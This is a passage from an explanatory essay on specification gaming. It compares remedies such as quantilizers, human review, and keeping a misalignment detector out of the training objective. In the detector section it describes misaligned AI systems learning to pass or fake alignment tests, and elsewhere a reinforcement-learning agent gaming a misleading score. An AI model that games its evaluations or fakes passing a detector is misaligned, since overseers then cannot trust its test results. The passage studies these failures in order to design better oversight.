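Review also takes time, so organizations in a hurry tend to do less of it. At 20 seconds per person, the fastest pace Israeli officers described, checking all 37,000 people marked by Lavender would take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes per person it would take about 6,200 hours, and ten minutes is still a short time to find out who else lives in a house.

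None of the tax, policing or military evidence measures how often reviewers stop a system that is confident, correct and about to do harm. An organization could measure this by mixing known bad proposals with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones its reviewers reject. It would need to vary the confidence score shown beside each proposal, since a reviewer may reject a low-confidence shot over a colony but approve a high-confidence one.

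### Optimizing less

Another approach keeps the flawed objective but optimizes it less strongly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such design, the quantilizer, by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks these actions by the objective, keeps the best fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

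A q-quantilizer limits expected harm because an action that normally has probability D(a) now has a probability of at most D(a)/q. As long as harm is never negative, its expected amount is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level, which is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or where it occurs.

Suppose human pilots flew to the colony 2% of the time and to open ground otherwise, and a quantilizer ranks their flights by confirmation probability.

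| Policy | Flights to the colony | Harm per flight | Net value per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the pilots | 2% | 1.14 | 5.91 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 20% | 2.40 | 5.10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.02 | 100% | 8.00 | 1.50 |

The 0.1-quantilizer is far better than the drone that always goes to the colony, and its harm is well within the limit of 11.4. But it is worse than copying the pilots, because the ranking favours the wrong place. If the pilots had gone to the colony 10% of the time, the top tenth would all be colony flights, and the quantilizer would do as much damage as a maximizer. The design protects against actions that people rarely take, but it isn't unusual for people to act where things are easy to see.

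*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee holds. Real performance is the score plus everything the score leaves out. Suppose the score leaves out only harm, and that harm averages at most k when people act normally. Then a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If the omitted part could be good or bad without limit, only copying people has any guarantee. If it could be very good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes from either copying people or optimizing fully, and a quantilizer does worse than the better of the two.

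Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than fully optimizing agents in all three games. But the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The formal guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts and could only approximate the ideal design, which may explain some of the gap between theory and results.

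Ten times the ordinary harm may also be too much. If ordinary audits wrongly deny 1,000 families their refunds, the guarantee at q = 0.1 allows up to 10,000. A designer who can't accept any increase has to set q to 1, and the system then just imitates normal behaviour. Quantilizers suit tasks where normal behaviour is very safe and the top tenth of it is much more useful than the average.

MIRI acknowledges that the design depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and works badly in repeated games. One reason is that small increases in probability multiply over repeated actions. Suppose the protected birds abandon the colony after five visits in a row. The probability that five particular flights in a row all go to the colony is about 3 in a billion for the pilots and about 3 in 10,000 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which is 100,000 times as high.

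Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since picking the best of n answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as before. Choosing among 10 answers multiplies expected harm by no more than 10. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, too many for the limit to offer any real protection.

### Keeping a detector out of the objective

A developer with a test for bad behaviour can either train the system to pass the test or save the test for a final check. An argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, compares the two with a simple calculation. Suppose 90% of the ways to train an AI system produce a misaligned one, meaning one that doesn't pursue what the developer intends. Suppose also that a detector passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but that a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass.

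If the developer trains against the detector, misaligned systems learn to pass it, so the chance that a passing system is aligned stays near 10%. If the developer instead trains without the detector, tests each finished system, and discards the failures, half of the systems that pass are aligned. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.

Raising the chance of alignment from 10% to 50% means discarding most systems. Only 18% pass, so the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average to get one that does. A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, describes hypothetical training runs that cost $10 billion each, which would put the average bill at about $56 billion. A weak detector helps much less. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance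 of alignment only to about 2%.

The reply argues that neither method is always better. The odds that a passing system is aligned equal the original odds multiplied by how many times more likely an aligned system is to pass than a misaligned one. The detector above multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance. If training against the detector made every system pass but also made 60% of systems aligned, the developer would do better to train against it. This might happen if early training shapes a system's goals before the system is capable enough to fake a result.

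It also objects that attempts aren't independent, because they all rely on the same people, data and assumptions. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 20% of systems aligned, or hard, with none aligned. If the first system passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But if ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, its chance is only about 19%, because the failures are evidence that alignment is hard. Developers who study each failure and adjust the next attempt are also partly optimizing against the detector, even if the training objective never includes it.

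A developer also has to know how good the detector is. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different for a test that catches 60% of bad cases than for one that catches 99%. If neither test raises false alarms, about 2.1% of the cases that pass the weaker test are bad, compared with 0.03% for the stronger one.

For the drone, the detector could be a count of damaged nests that never enters the flight planner's score. If the agency trained on the count, the planner might learn to do damage that the counters miss, as in the reed bed. If the agency uses the count only to choose between planners, it can reject harmful ones, but this doesn't change what each planner optimizes for. If every planner maximizes confirmed culls, they will all send the drone to the colony and fail the check, and the agency will know not to use them but will still have no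 good planner.

### The remedies compared

The remedies tested in tax enforcement, policing and AI training also mostly leave both conditions in place.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the objective | Omitted harm | Calculation | Someone has to measure and price the harm |
| Harm limit | Omitted harm, but only above the limit | Calculation | Harm below the limit counts for nothing |
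| Value of information | Neither | Calculation | Useful only if harm is in the objective |
| Better sensing in poorly observed places | The link between harm and visibility | Search theory | More surveillance |
| Random sampling | Neither | Random tax audits | Some actions are wasteful or harmful |
| Abstaining when unsure | Neither | Five datasets | Can widen gaps between groups |
| Human review triggered by harm | Omitted harm, in part | Calculation | Takes time and needs independent information |
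| Quantilizer | Neither | Proof and three simulated games | Allows up to 1/q times the ordinary harm |
| Detector saved for a final check | Omitted harm, in part | Calculation | Many discarded systems |
| Predicting amounts of missing tax | Neither | Random tax audits | More audits find nothing |
| Filtering police records | Neither | Simulations | Doesn't correct for crime that is easier to see |
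| Uncertainty penalty | Neither | Language-model experiments | Lowers the scores of good but unusual answers |
| Treating the written reward as evidence | Omitted harm, if the danger is unfamiliar | Simulated robot | Also avoids unfamiliar places that are safe |
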